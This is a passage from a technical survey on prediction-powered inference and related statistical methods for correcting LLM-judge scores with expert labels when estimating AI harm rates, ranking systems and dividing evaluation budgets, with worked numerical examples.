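In the worked example, the judge flagged 12% of the 1,800 unpaired transcripts. Of the 200 paired transcripts, it flagged 15% and the experts called 10% harmful. The corrected estimate of the harmful rate is therefore 12% − (15% − 10%) = 7%.

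The judge's bias cancels because it enters the two parts with opposite signs. If a harsher prompt made the judge flag an extra 10% of transcripts in both groups, the first part would rise by ten points and the second would fall by ten. The team doesn't need to know how or why the judge errs, but the paired cases must be a random sample from the same population as the unpaired ones. Otherwise, the bias measured on one group may not apply to the other.

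With n paired and N unpaired cases, the variance of the estimate is

Var(G) / N + Var(H − G) / n

On the paired transcripts, Var(G) is 0.1275 and Var(H − G) is 0.0875, which gives plain PPI a standard error of 2.3 points. This is slightly less precise than using the experts' verdicts alone, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states that, when unpaired cases are plentiful, plain PPI is worse than the costly labels alone if Var(G) is more than twice the covariance of H and G. The covariance is the average of H × G minus the product of the two averages, or 16/200 − 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.065. Twice that is 0.130, barely above the Var(G) of 0.1275, so even unlimited judge scores would give plain PPI only a tiny advantage over the costly labels alone.

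### Giving the judge the right weight

Plain PPI adjusts too much for changes in the judge's flag rate. That rate was three percentage points lower on the unpaired transcripts than on the paired ones, and PPI lowered the experts' 10% harm rate by the full three points. But only about half of the flagged transcripts are harmful, so a three-point drop in the flag rate should mean a smaller drop in the harm rate.

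*PPI++* (2023) therefore introduced a weight, λ, on the judge:

estimate = average of H on paired cases + λ × (average of G on unpaired cases − average of G on paired cases)

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two averages of G are equal in the long run and their difference is zero on average. The variance is a quadratic function of λ:

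[Var(H) − 2λ Cov(H, G) + λ² (1 + n/N) Var(G)] / n

It is smallest at

λ = Cov(H, G) / [(1 + n/N) Var(G)]

which in the example is 0.065 / (1.111 × 0.1275) = 0.46. The tuned estimate is 10% − 0.46 × 3 points, or 8.6%.

| Method | Weight on the judge | Estimated harm rate | Standard error (points) | Worth in expert reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 0 | 10.0% | 2.1 | 200 |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 7.0% | 2.3 | 177 |
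| Tuned PPI | 0.46 | 8.6% | 1.7 | 299 |

Recalibration by flag also gave 8.6%, because the two methods are the same calculation here. Recalibration multiplies the gap between the paired flag rate and the flag rate over all 2,000 transcripts, which is 2.7 points lower, by Cov(H, G) / Var(G), or 0.51. Tuned PPI compares the paired rate with the rate over only the 1,800 unpaired transcripts, which is 3 points lower, but the factor 1 + n/N reduces its weight to 0.46. Both adjustments are therefore about 1.4 points.

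With graded scores, tuned PPI corresponds to recalibration with a straight line. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* compares later variants, some of which can do better by letting λ differ between groups of cases.

The tuned estimate could change the team's decision about whether to investigate. With a flat prior, the experts' verdicts gave a 22% chance, above the team's 10% limit, that over 12% of transcripts are harmful. The tuned estimate puts that chance at about 3% if its error is treated as normally distributed. It improves on the earlier result by accounting for the fact that the experts' sample happened to contain unusually many flagged transcripts, which the priors in the previous section didn't use.

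*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different test for certifying that a failure rate is below a threshold. It uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, as Rogan–Gladen does, and allows for the uncertainty in both. To certify that the example system's failure rate is below 12%, with a 5% risk of error, the judge must flag fewer than 12.8% of the unpaired transcripts. It flagged 12%, so the system passes. The system also passes with tuned PPI, but not with the experts' verdicts alone. Feng and colleagues found that their test generally had less power than PPI, but they accept this because the test shows which of the judge's errors cause problems and how good a judge has to be to help at all.

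### The limit on savings

As the number of unpaired cases grows, the variance of tuned PPI approaches (1 − ρ²) Var(H) / n, where ρ is the correlation between H and G. Tuned PPI can therefore make n labels as precise as at most n/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone. In the example ρ² is 0.37, so the factor is 1.58 and the 200 reads can be as precise as at most 317. With the 1,800 judge scores they are already as precise as 299, and unlimited further scores would add only 18.

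Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased estimate based only on the scores, and not on the content of the cases, has a lower variance than tuned PPI.

A judge's agreement with experts is a poor guide to how many expert reads it saves. Suppose 5% of a system's transcripts are harmful and a judge flags 5% at random. That judge is unbiased and agrees with the experts 90.5% of the time, but it saves no expert reads because its flags are unrelated to which transcripts are harmful. Dorner and colleagues showed that such a judge can exist at any level of agreement from 50% to just under 100%.

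### When the judge is weaker than the system

Developers most want cheap evaluation for their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that when a model is better than its judge, the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

Let b be the share of the system's outputs that are correct, or safe. The theorem applies if the share of the judge's scores that match the true scores is at least one half and at most b. The judge then makes at least as many mistakes as the system, and ρ² is at most one half.

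Recalibration turns each of the judge's verdicts into a probability r that the output is correct, which leaves an uncertainty of r(1 − r). Under the theorem's condition, this averages at least (1 − b)/2, where b is the system's accuracy. The uncertainty before seeing the verdict was b(1 − b), so at least 1/(2b) of it remains on average, and the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 2b. This limit is 1.8 for a system that is right 90% of the time and 1.4 for one that is right 70% of the time. It approaches two only for systems that are almost always right.

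A judge can reach the limit only if all its mistakes are of one kind. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. The judge is then correct about 90 answers, as many as the system, and the factor is exactly 1.8.

The theorem assumes that both scores are yes or no and that the team samples cases uniformly at random. Its condition is most natural when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, such as when a judge marks a multiple-choice test using its own answers. If the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts, a similar limit holds for tuned PPI, but Dorner and colleagues didn't prove it for every unbiased method.

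A more general version of this limit covers better judges. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the system, the limit is 2/ε, so a judge with half as many mistakes could at best quadruple the effective number of labels. In the worked example, the judge made 18 mistakes on 200 transcripts and the system produced 20 harmful ones, so ε is 0.9 and the limit is 2.2, well above the 1.58 that this judge's correlation allows.

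This limits how much a judge can help in evaluating very safe systems. If only 1% of a system's transcripts are harmful, the judge must be wrong about fewer than 1% of all the transcripts to have any chance of making the experts' labels as informative as more than twice as many. The judge in the example wrongly flags 7.8% of harmless transcripts.

### How a good judge can reverse a ranking

Without correction, a weaker judge can also rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a judge grades answers to 100 yes-or-no questions against its own, of which 80 are right. System A gets those 80 questions right and 5 more, and system B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks right answers as wrong and wrong answers, which match its own, as right. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 85, although B answered 10 more questions correctly.

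Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions if every system is right wherever the judge is right. They also produced it artificially on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers to make improved versions. GPT-4, which was right on 84% of the questions, judged these versions and ranked them in reverse order. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B judged the ten best models on a 2024 leaderboard. Despite an accuracy of 79%, it mixed up their order, though without fully reversing it.

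A judge's errors do much less damage to the ranking when they are unrelated to the errors of the systems it scores. When the researchers replaced the judge with one that gave the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong one at random, the ranking was almost perfect. In the worst case, though, a judge that agrees with experts 91% of the time, as in the worked example, orders two systems correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 18 points. PPI corrects the order, given enough labels, but it needs paired cases from every system in the comparison.

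Dorner and colleagues also measured how much various judges could save in practice, using models from 2024 or earlier. On MMLU, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers, the factor was below two for all six chatbots with GPT-4 as the judge. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped on MMLU. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor then slightly exceeded two for a model only 5% less accurate.

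Newer judges change which evaluations the theorem applies to. A current model may make far fewer mistakes than an older or smaller model it judges, and such evaluations are common because many products use smaller models to save money. Judging can also be much easier than doing the task, or a developer may have enough data to train a specialised judge. But a team that evaluates a new frontier model with last year's model is still likely to meet the theorem's condition.

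Dividing the cases into groups can partly avoid this limit, since a judge that is weaker than the evaluated model overall may be stronger on some subjects. This rarely helped in the 2024 experiments. When Claude judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in only 6 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

### Bayesian versions

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) replaces the variance formulas with simulation. The analyst gives each unknown quantity a posterior distribution, draws 10,000 values from each, combines them into 10,000 estimates, and takes the interval from the sorted estimates.

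For a judge that gives flags, a method called the chain rule estimate recalibrates by flag, using beta posteriors for the flag rate and for the harm rates among flagged and unflagged transcripts. With weak priors, the estimate in the worked example is 8.7%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 12%. Every draw is a valid rate, so the interval can't extend below zero, whereas one from a normal approximation can when harm is rare. The same method can include transcripts for which the judge gave no usable verdict by treating "unknown" as a third kind of flag.

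Simulation also makes other estimates easy to design. Hofer and colleagues divided cases into five equal groups by judge score and corrected each group separately, which helps when a judge's scores are too high at one end of its scale and too low at the other. They tried this on two sets of summaries and two sets of answers with cited sources, using 300 human labels each time.

| 95% interval for the average score | Width over the four datasets |
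|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.107 to 0.112 |
| Plain PPI | 0.096 to 0.104 |
| Correction within five groups | 0.080 to 0.100 |

The grouped method did better than plain PPI only with more than about 100 to 150 labels, because with fewer labels each group's correction was too noisy. For versions that also used the labels to choose the number of groups and their boundaries, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 86% to 92% of the time.

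Bayesian PPI with weak priors gave almost the same intervals as ordinary PPI in these experiments. The choice between them matters more when the team has real prior information about the judge's bias.

If the team in the worked example combines tuned PPI with the prior from past systems, in which the judge's bias averages 4 points with a spread of 2, the estimate is 8.5% with a standard error of 1.4 points. This is as precise as if the experts had read about 455 transcripts, well above the 317 that any unbiased estimate could match using the new system's scores alone. But if the judge's true bias on this system were 10 points, the combined estimate would be about 2.3 points too high on average, whereas PPI alone would still be right on average.

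### Keeping the guarantee while using a prior

A frequentist 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions, whatever that value is. A Bayesian 95% interval captures it 95% of the time only on average over systems that vary as the prior describes. For an unusual system, the rate can be much lower. A developer that tests dozens of similar versions may reasonably accept this to get shorter intervals. A regulator that tests a single system, whose developer may have trained it against the same judge, has more reason to want the frequentist guarantee.

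*FAB-PPI* (Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) combines the two approaches. It puts a prior on the correction, the average of H − G, but uses the prior only to shape the interval. Of the many procedures whose intervals contain the true correction 95% of the time, it uses the one with the shortest expected interval if the prior is right. A wrong prior makes the interval longer, but the interval still contains the true value as often as it should.

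The recommended prior is the horseshoe, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. It suits a judge that is usually almost unbiased but occasionally very wrong. The interval is shorter than PPI's when the measured correction is near zero, becomes longer as the correction moves away from zero, and returns to PPI's length when the correction is very large. With a normal prior, the interval keeps growing as the judge's bias grows.

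Cortinovis and Caron tested FAB-PPI on data that PPI researchers commonly use. It had lower errors and shorter intervals than PPI when estimating averages from protein, galaxy and forest data, where the predictions were good. On gene activity data, where the predictions were heavily biased, the horseshoe version matched PPI and the normal version did far worse. In a regression on census data, the horseshoe version did worse than PPI for one coefficient when there were few labels, but caught up as the number of labels grew. The horseshoe prior's heavy tails therefore limit the harm from a wrong prior, but a moderately biased proxy can still make FAB-PPI worse than PPI.

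The judge in the worked example seems to be such a proxy. Its correction is −5 points, with a standard error of 2.1, so a prior centered on zero bias would be unlikely to help. The team could first subtract the usual 4 points from the judge's scores, which would leave a correction of −1 point, close to zero, where the horseshoe prior peaks. This would use the past systems while keeping the frequentist guarantee. A fully Bayesian analysis would gain more if the past systems are a good guide, but it would also lose more if they aren't.

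### Small samples

The guarantees of PPI, its tuned version and FAB-PPI all rely on approximations that improve as the number of labels grows, and they can fail completely when labels are few and harm is rare. If 10% of transcripts are harmful and experts read only 15, they have a 21% chance of finding none that are harmful. Tuned PPI would then set the judge's weight to zero and estimate a harm rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. A Bayesian analysis of the same 15 verdicts with a weak beta prior would give an interval from 0% to about 15%. That interval is more sensible, but with so little data it depends considerably on the choice of prior.

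In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to study small evaluations and built the recommended methods into a Python package, evalstats. The package reports no PPI results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises at least 30 for each system or condition. When there are few labels, the package also pulls the judge's weight towards a more stable value, because a weight estimated from so little data is unreliable. In a final check of more than 700,000 simulated analyses, with sample sizes from 15 to 1,000, the package's intervals contained the true values about as often as they should.

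Thirty labels may be enough for a five-point quality score but are too few for rare harms. At a harm rate of 10%, experts would find about three harmful transcripts among 30, and three cases provide very little information about how often the judge misses harm.

Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals when there are fewer than 100 cases. In the simulations, these intervals were too narrow for almost every kind of data. This matters for teams that resample whole groups of transcripts, since they may have few groups even when they have many transcripts.

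The simulations also show that skipping the correction is risky even when a judge agrees well with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between conditions that people would rate equally, and counted how often the judge's raw scores showed a significant difference. For five-point scores, these false findings were most common when agreement statistics were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call almost perfect. For yes-or-no scores, false findings became rarer as Cohen's kappa rose, but could still occur about 37% of the time at a kappa of 0.81. This is probably because a judge with little random error gives precise averages, so even a small bias towards one condition looks significant.

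In a constructed example of the opposite mistake, the judge hides a real improvement. A student tests whether a new prompt improves an AI system's feedback, using 60 practice interviews. The prompt raises quality by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortens the feedback, and the judge scores long answers higher. The difference in the judge's raw scores is −0.08 points (interval −1.15 to 0.98). The student then labels 15 items under each condition. Agreement with the judge is 0.83, which would normally be reassuring, but the corrected difference is 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32).

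Arawjo recommends using a judge whose squared correlation with people is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. In the simulations, a judge that met the 0.4 threshold made each human label worth 1.57 labels on average. The judge in the worked example falls just short of 0.4, but running it on every transcript cost $100 and added the equivalent of 99 expert reads, which would have cost $1,980. The thresholds make more sense when building and checking a judge takes weeks of work.

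### Robots in simulation and in reality

Badithela and colleagues used PPI to combine real robot trials with simulated ones. In each experiment, they ran 60 trials both on the real arm and in the simulator, and added hundreds or thousands of trials in the simulator only. Their intervals are valid for any number of trials because the method requires only that the scores lie between 0 and 1.

One policy had learned to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and the researchers tested it on other objects. The interval for its average score was 0.187 wide with 60 real trials alone, and 0.16 wide with 700 simulated objects added. The other policy, π0, is a general-purpose model that the researchers trained further on seven objects.

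| Policy | Correlation between simulation and reality | Largest possible saving (ρ²) | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | 52% | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 35% | Over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | Below 1% | None |

The savings are well below the theoretical limit, partly because the method gives the simulator full weight instead of tuning that weight, and partly because intervals that hold at any sample size must be wider. In the third experiment, correcting for the simulator's errors added more noise than the real trials had on their own, so no number of simulations could help.

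The researchers raised the correlation without running more real trials. For each real starting position, they ran the simulator from 20 slightly different positions and averaged the results, which removed some of the randomness in G. A team could similarly run a judge several times on each transcript and average its scores, though this wouldn't remove errors the judge makes every time.

The assumption that both sets of items come from the same population is less secure here than in the worked example. The 200 transcripts that experts read were a random sample of the 2,000, but the extra simulated objects and the 120 or so real ones came from different collections. Badithela and colleagues removed simulated objects with no real counterpart in category or shape. If the remaining ones were still easier or harder to handle than the real objects, the estimate would be biased, and the interval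 wouldn't reflect that bias.

### Ranking proxies by the labels they save

A team that plans to correct its proxy anyway should choose the one that saves the most human labels. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) score automatic metrics by their prediction-powered saving ratio. For each pair of systems, they calculate two differences on every input, one between the systems' human scores and one between their metric scores. The ratio is the squared correlation between these differences, averaged over all pairs of systems. A ratio of 0.4 means that a team using the metric can reach the same precision with about 40% fewer human labels.

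The researchers tested the saving ratio on six sets of machine translations from 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 systems and 25 to 35 metrics. Other measures usually compare a metric's average score for each system with the human average, which leaves only 11 to 17 data points. The saving ratio uses the scores for individual sentences, so it can separate metrics better. On the Japanese–English data, the researchers found significant differences between 500 of the 595 pairs of metrics with the saving ratio, and 389 with the correlation of system averages. The saving ratio's rankings also changed less when they used only part of the data.

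The experiments confirmed that metrics need correcting. On one dataset, 95% intervals from the raw scores of GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. With PPI, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

Scoring both systems on the same inputs also reduced the number of labels needed. With PPI, using different inputs for the two systems raised the variance by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. In simulations with small samples and many extreme scores, however, the standard PPI significance test could report a difference too often when none existed. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test that repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce. This test is somewhat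 less likely to detect a real difference, and it assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

The saving ratio squares the correlation, so it does not depend on whether the correlation is positive or negative. A metric that consistently gives better translations lower scores can still have a high ratio, because PPI would give it a negative weight. Used without human labels, that metric would rank the systems backwards.

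## Dividing the budget between cheap and costly evaluation

In the worked example, the team had already bought its 200 expert reads. A team that starts with $4,000 and no results has to decide how many judge scores and how many reads to buy, and which transcripts the experts should see.

### How many cases to send to experts

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the judge scores every case, at a cost of c_g each, and that a random draw with probability p decides whether an expert also scores it, at a cost of c_h. With T cases, the variance of the PPI estimate is

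[Var(H) − M + M / p] / T

where M is the average squared difference between H and G. If p is 1, this is Var(H) / T, the same as for experts alone. A lower p increases the M / p term, because fewer reads have to correct the judge's errors, but it also makes each case cheaper, so a budget B covers more of them: T = B / (c_g + p × c_h). The best compromise is

p = √[(c_g / c_h) × M / (Var(H) − M)]

The first ratio is the judge's price relative to the expert's. The second divides the variation in expert verdicts that the judge fails to account for by the variation it does account for. A more expensive or less accurate judge raises p. If M exceeds about c_h / (c_h + c_g) of Var(H), the formula no longer applies and the team should send every case to the experts.

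The raw judge in the worked example falls on the wrong side of that line. Its 18 mistakes on 200 transcripts give an M of 0.09, which equals Var(H), so the rule says to ignore the judge. Recalibration by flag lowers M to 0.057, and the formula then gives

p = √[0.0025 × 0.057 / 0.033] = 6.6%

At that rate, $4,000 buys about 2,940 judge scores and 193 expert reads, and the standard error is 1.75 points. Spending the whole budget on expert reads buys 200, only seven more, and the standard error is 2.12 points.

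It has only 2,000 transcripts, however, and Angelopoulos and colleagues leave limited supplies of cases to future work. The limit hardly matters here. If the judge scores all 2,000 and the remaining $3,900 pays for 195 reads, the standard error is 1.76 points. Halving or doubling the rate raises the standard error only to 1.77, so a rough guess at M is good enough for planning.

Substituting the best p back into the variance gives the lowest value that a budget B can achieve:

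[√(c_h × M) + √(c_g × (Var(H) − M))]² / B

This also shows that using a judge as accurate as the recalibrated one would be better than spending the whole budget on experts, as long as the judge cost less than about $2.29 per transcript.

### Sending experts the cases the judge is likely to get wrong

A fixed rate treats all transcripts alike, although the judge is much less reliable on some than on others. The active version of the rule sends case x to an expert with probability

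π(x) = min(γ × √u(x), 1)

where u(x) is the judge's expected squared error on that kind of case and γ depends on the prices. Reading a group of cases at rate π costs an amount proportional to π and leaves a variance proportional to u / π, and the square root gives the best balance between the two. The rule clips the probability at 1, so experts read every case whose expected error is above a certain level.

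After recalibration, a flagged transcript has a 53.3% chance of being harmful, so u is 0.533 × 0.467 = 0.249. For an unflagged transcript, u is 0.023. The square roots of u are 0.50 and 0.15, so experts should read flagged transcripts 3.3 times as often as unflagged ones. The best reading rates are 13.7% for flagged transcripts and 4.2% for unflagged ones.

| Plan for $4,000 | Judge scores | Expert reads | Standard error (points) | Worth in expert reads |
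|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 0 | 200 | 2.12 | 200 |
| Best fixed rate | 2,940 | 193 | 1.75 | 294 |
| Best active rates | 3,420 | 191 | 1.50 | 398 |

The last figure exceeds 317, the most that 200 randomly chosen reads could be worth with this judge. That limit doesn't apply when the team chooses which transcripts experts read. With only the 2,000 transcripts, the active plan still achieves 1.51 points.

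The rate for unflagged transcripts depends on an estimate from only four misses. If the judge actually missed harm in 6% of unflagged transcripts, which is the top of the interval, the best ratio between the two rates would be 2.1 instead of 3.3. Using the wrong ratio would make the result less precise but would not bias it if the team weighted the reads correctly.

### Why the reads need weights

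As with the earlier sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged transcripts, the reads need weights, so the estimate divides each correction by the case's probability of being read:

estimate = average over all cases of [G + (H − G) / π for cases that experts read, and G for the others]

For example, suppose a team has 800 easy transcripts and 200 hard ones. The judge flags 5% of the easy transcripts as harmful, as would the experts. The judge flags 20% of the hard ones, but the experts would flag 40%. The true rate across all the transcripts is therefore 12%, and the judge's is 8%. If the experts read 10% of the easy transcripts (80) and half of the hard ones (100), they find 20 more harmful transcripts than the judge flagged among those 180, all of them hard.

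Averaging the corrections without weights gives 20/180, or 11.1 points, which makes the estimate 19.1%. With weights, each hard read counts for two transcripts, so the total correction is 40 in 1,000, or 4 points, and the estimate is the correct 12%. If the team read a million transcripts at the same rates without using weights, its estimate would still be about 19.1%.

The weights can also make an estimate unstable. At a reading rate of 4.2%, one harmful transcript that the judge missed counts as 24, and at 0.5% it would count as 200. Setting a minimum rate for every kind of case limits this instability. The team also has to record each transcript's selection probability when drawing the sample, because the probability may be impossible to reconstruct later if the rates have changed.

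### Not knowing where the judge errs

Before a team has paired data, it doesn't know u(x). Angelopoulos and colleagues tried two solutions to this cold-start problem. One uses the judge's error rates on a related dataset. The other sends the first 200 cases to the strong rater and estimates the error rates from those.

They tested the first method on comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena. Their strong rater was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and their weak rater was a small Gemma model that they had trained on other pairs of models to predict those verdicts. The active rule brought the typical error down to 5 points with about 40% of the budget that the strong rater alone would have needed.

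Starting with 200 labelled cases produced smaller gains, partly because 200 labels already give a fairly precise estimate. This method would use up the whole budget of the team in the worked example. A pilot of 50 random reads would cost $1,000 but contain only about one harmful transcript that the judge missed, which is too few to set a rate for unflagged transcripts. Error rates from earlier systems would be a better starting point.

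The active rule was only slightly better than the best fixed rate on the full Arena data and on AQA, a set of human-rated answers with sources, where the weak rater's estimates of its own uncertainty didn't vary much. The active rule did better on an altered version of the Arena data that kept only the cases where the weak rater was most or least certain. It often improved considerably when the researchers used the weak rater's actual errors to set the probabilities. The gain in practice therefore depends on how well a team can predict the weak rater's errors. The best fixed rate doesn't require such predictions, and it beat the strong rater alone in all the experiments.

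### One recalibration for several systems

A team that evaluates several systems can recalibrate its judge once and use the result for all of them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* has a rule for dividing the budget in this case, which it calls the Square Root Law. A simple version follows from the same reasoning as before. Suppose the team buys m expert reads in total and n judge scores for each of K systems. The variance of each system's estimate is roughly

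(Var(H) − M) / n + M / m

and the total cost is K × c_g × n + c_h × m. The variance is lowest when

m / n = √[K × (c_g / c_h) × M / (Var(H) − M)]

For one system, this equals p, the best fixed rate. For K systems, the number of reads per judge score grows with the square root of K, because every system benefits from each read.

With five systems like the one in the worked example, the ratio is 14.6%. A budget of $4,000 buys 184 reads in total and about 1,260 judge scores per system, which gives each system's harm rate a standard error of 1.8 points. Five separate evaluations at $800 each would have standard errors of 3.9 points. The gain in precision is real only if the same recalibration suits all five systems, so the reads should include some from each system. Those reads can also be used to check whether the recalibration transfers.

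At the best split, cheap and costly evaluation each take a share of the spending equal to their share of the variance, so comparing these shares is an easy way to check a plan. *Causal Judge Evaluation* compared five systems on 4,961 Arena prompts, with GPT-5 as the costly rater at 16 times the judge's price. With costly labels for 5% of the prompts, it ordered 99% of pairs of systems correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. But the labels took only about 14% of the spending, while uncertainty about using them to recalibrate the judge's scores caused about 90% of the variance. Spending more of the budget on labels would have made the scores more accurate. Ranking the systems was easier than scoring them accurately, partly because one of the five was deliberately unhelpful and appeared in four of the ten pairs.

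### Proxies at different prices

A team may also have several raters to choose from, such as a small model, a large model, and the large model with more time to reason. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends PPI to this situation with a method called MultiPPI. The method calculates how many cases each combination of raters should score, and how much weight each score should get, from the price of each combination and estimates of how the raters' scores vary together.

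One possible result is a cascade. The cheapest judge scores the most cases, a better judge scores fewer, and experts score the fewest. The better judge corrects the cheap one, and the experts correct the better judge:

estimate = average of (H − λ₁G₁) + average of (λ₁G₁ − λ₂G₂) + average of λ₂G₂

Here G₁ is the better judge's score and G₂ is the cheap judge's score. Each average uses a separate set of cases, larger than the set for the previous average.

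Suppose the team in the worked example could add a better judge that costs $1 per transcript and has a squared correlation of 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.37 for the $0.05 judge. Suppose also that the cheap judge's flag adds no information once the better judge's score is known. The best plan for $4,000 is then about 164 expert reads, 560 scores from the better judge and 3,150 from the cheap one. This plan has a standard error of 1.63 points, compared with 1.75 without the better judge and 1.71 without the cheap one.

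A middle-priced judge is worth including when

√[c_h(1 − r₁)] + √[c₁(r₁ − r₂)] < √[c_h(1 − r₂)]

where c₁ is its price, r₁ is its squared correlation with the experts and r₂ is the cheap judge's. In the example it would be worth up to about $2.28 per transcript. If its squared correlation were only 0.45, it would be worth at most $0.69, and the team should not buy it for $1. What counts is how much it adds to the cheap judge.

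Cowen-Breen and colleagues found a case of this in Chatbot Arena data, starting with 250 human labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, run without extra reasoning, correlated no better with human votes than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using Pro as the only proxy was never the best choice. Flash alone was the best of the simpler methods when the budget was small, and using both models was better when it was large.

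In a second experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked mathematical solutions for errors, and the researchers stopped its reasoning after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words. The 125-word limit was best with a small budget, and longer limits became worthwhile as the budget grew. Longer reasoning did not generally reduce the bias, but it improved the correlation with the right answers, which is what matters for PPI.

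MultiPPI had lower error than all the simpler methods at every budget, both in these experiments and in a third on the accuracy of biographies. But it has to estimate the correlations from the labelled cases, and reusing those cases for the final estimate adds a small bias. In the biography experiment, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 94% of the time when the proxy budget was large and there were only 250 labels.

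### Why a judge alone can't pick the best system

Often the team only wants to find the best system. A judge's bias doesn't affect that choice if it is the same for every system, but if it differs between systems, the team may be unable to identify the best one using the judge alone.

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits*, give an example with two systems. An LLM judge passes half of each system's answers. For system A, the answers that pass are worth 1.0 to an expert and the others 0.2, so the average is 0.6. For system B, the values are 0.8 and 0, so the average is 0.4. If the two systems swapped values, B would be better, but the judge's verdicts would be the same. Any method that uses only those verdicts, however many it collects, must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations.

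This proof allows the biases to differ by any amount. A team that knows roughly how much they differ can still rule out weak systems from judge scores alone. If the judge's bias has a standard deviation of 2 points across systems, as in the earlier example of a prior, the difference between two systems' biases has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. With enough judge scores, a 10-point gap in flag rates would almost certainly reflect a real difference between the systems, but a 3-point gap could easily come from the judge's biases.

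### Auditing the close contenders

When the judge can't settle the order, the team needs some costly results, or audits. Giving every system the same number wastes money on systems that are clearly worse. The method of Ao and colleagues, PP-LUCB, decides after each result what to examine next:

1. Estimate each system's score from its judge scores and weighted audit corrections, with an interval around it.
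2. Find the system with the highest estimate (the leader) and, among the others, the one whose interval reaches highest (the challenger).
3. Have the judge score one new case from each of these two.
4. Audit each case with a probability proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on such cases, subject to a minimum.
5. Stop when the leader's interval lies entirely above all the others.

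PP-LUCB uses intervals that are valid at all times simultaneously, so a team can stop whenever it likes. They are wider than ordinary 95% intervals, which wouldn't work here because a team that checks them after every result and stops as soon as they separate has many chances to be misled by luck.

The amount of evidence needed to tell two systems apart is proportional to the inverse square of the gap between them. Ruling out a system 2 points behind the leader therefore takes about 25 times as much evidence as ruling out one 10 points behind, so most audits go to the systems closest to the leader.

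In simulations with four systems and audits that cost 20 times as much as judge scores, choosing which cases to audit by expected error cut the total cost by 48% to 50% compared with auditing a random tenth. For instance, when the best two systems were 10 points apart, the average cost fell from the equivalent of 1,552 judge calls to 809. Knowing the judge's true error rates from the start would have reduced the cost by about another 20%. The paper also reports that the judge alone never identified the best system in its simulations. This is weak evidence about judges whose bias varies between systems, because the simulated judge had the same bias for every system.

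*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper by the same group, shows how much the savings depend on knowing where the judge errs. In one simulation, the judge's errors had five times as much variance in half of the cases as in the other half. Auditing the high-variance cases 2.24 times as often (the square root of five) cut costs by 21.2% if the difference in variance was known in advance, but by only 7.8% if it had to be estimated along the way.

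The paper also includes three tests with language models, which gave mixed results.

| Task | Systems compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning priorities to support tickets | 3 | Chose the best in 40 of 40 runs, auditing 10% of cases |
| Handling a queue of support tickets | 6, with two tied for best | Chose one of the best two in 75% of runs with 6% of cases audited, and in 85% with 50% audited |
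| General conversation (MT-Bench) | 6 | Chose the best in 32% of 40 runs |

The perfect result was on an easy problem, because the three systems were about equally accurate and the winner's lead came from a penalty for long answers, which a computer can measure without any audit. In the queue test, the best two systems were only about 1.5 points ahead of the next two. Every setting averaged the maximum 500 steps, so the method returned its best guess when the budget ran out rather than an answer with guaranteed confidence. Auditing eight times as many cases improved that guess by only 10 percentage points. On MT-Bench, the method did better than chance (17%), but not well enough to be useful.

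Experts may take days to return a verdict. Ao and colleagues prove that PP-LUCB remains valid if it keeps running while it waits, as long as its confidence intervals account for the missing verdicts. Delays then postpone the decision but don't make it less reliable. In their test of this, all 60 runs reached the correct decision, but the two systems were easy to tell apart because one was right every time and the other only about 7% of the time.

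### Ranking systems by people's votes

Arena also chooses adaptively which systems to compare, but people's votes alone can still leave a lot of uncertainty. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th. The paper's method, PP-Rank, combines adaptively collected votes with a judge's predictions on prompts that have no votes.

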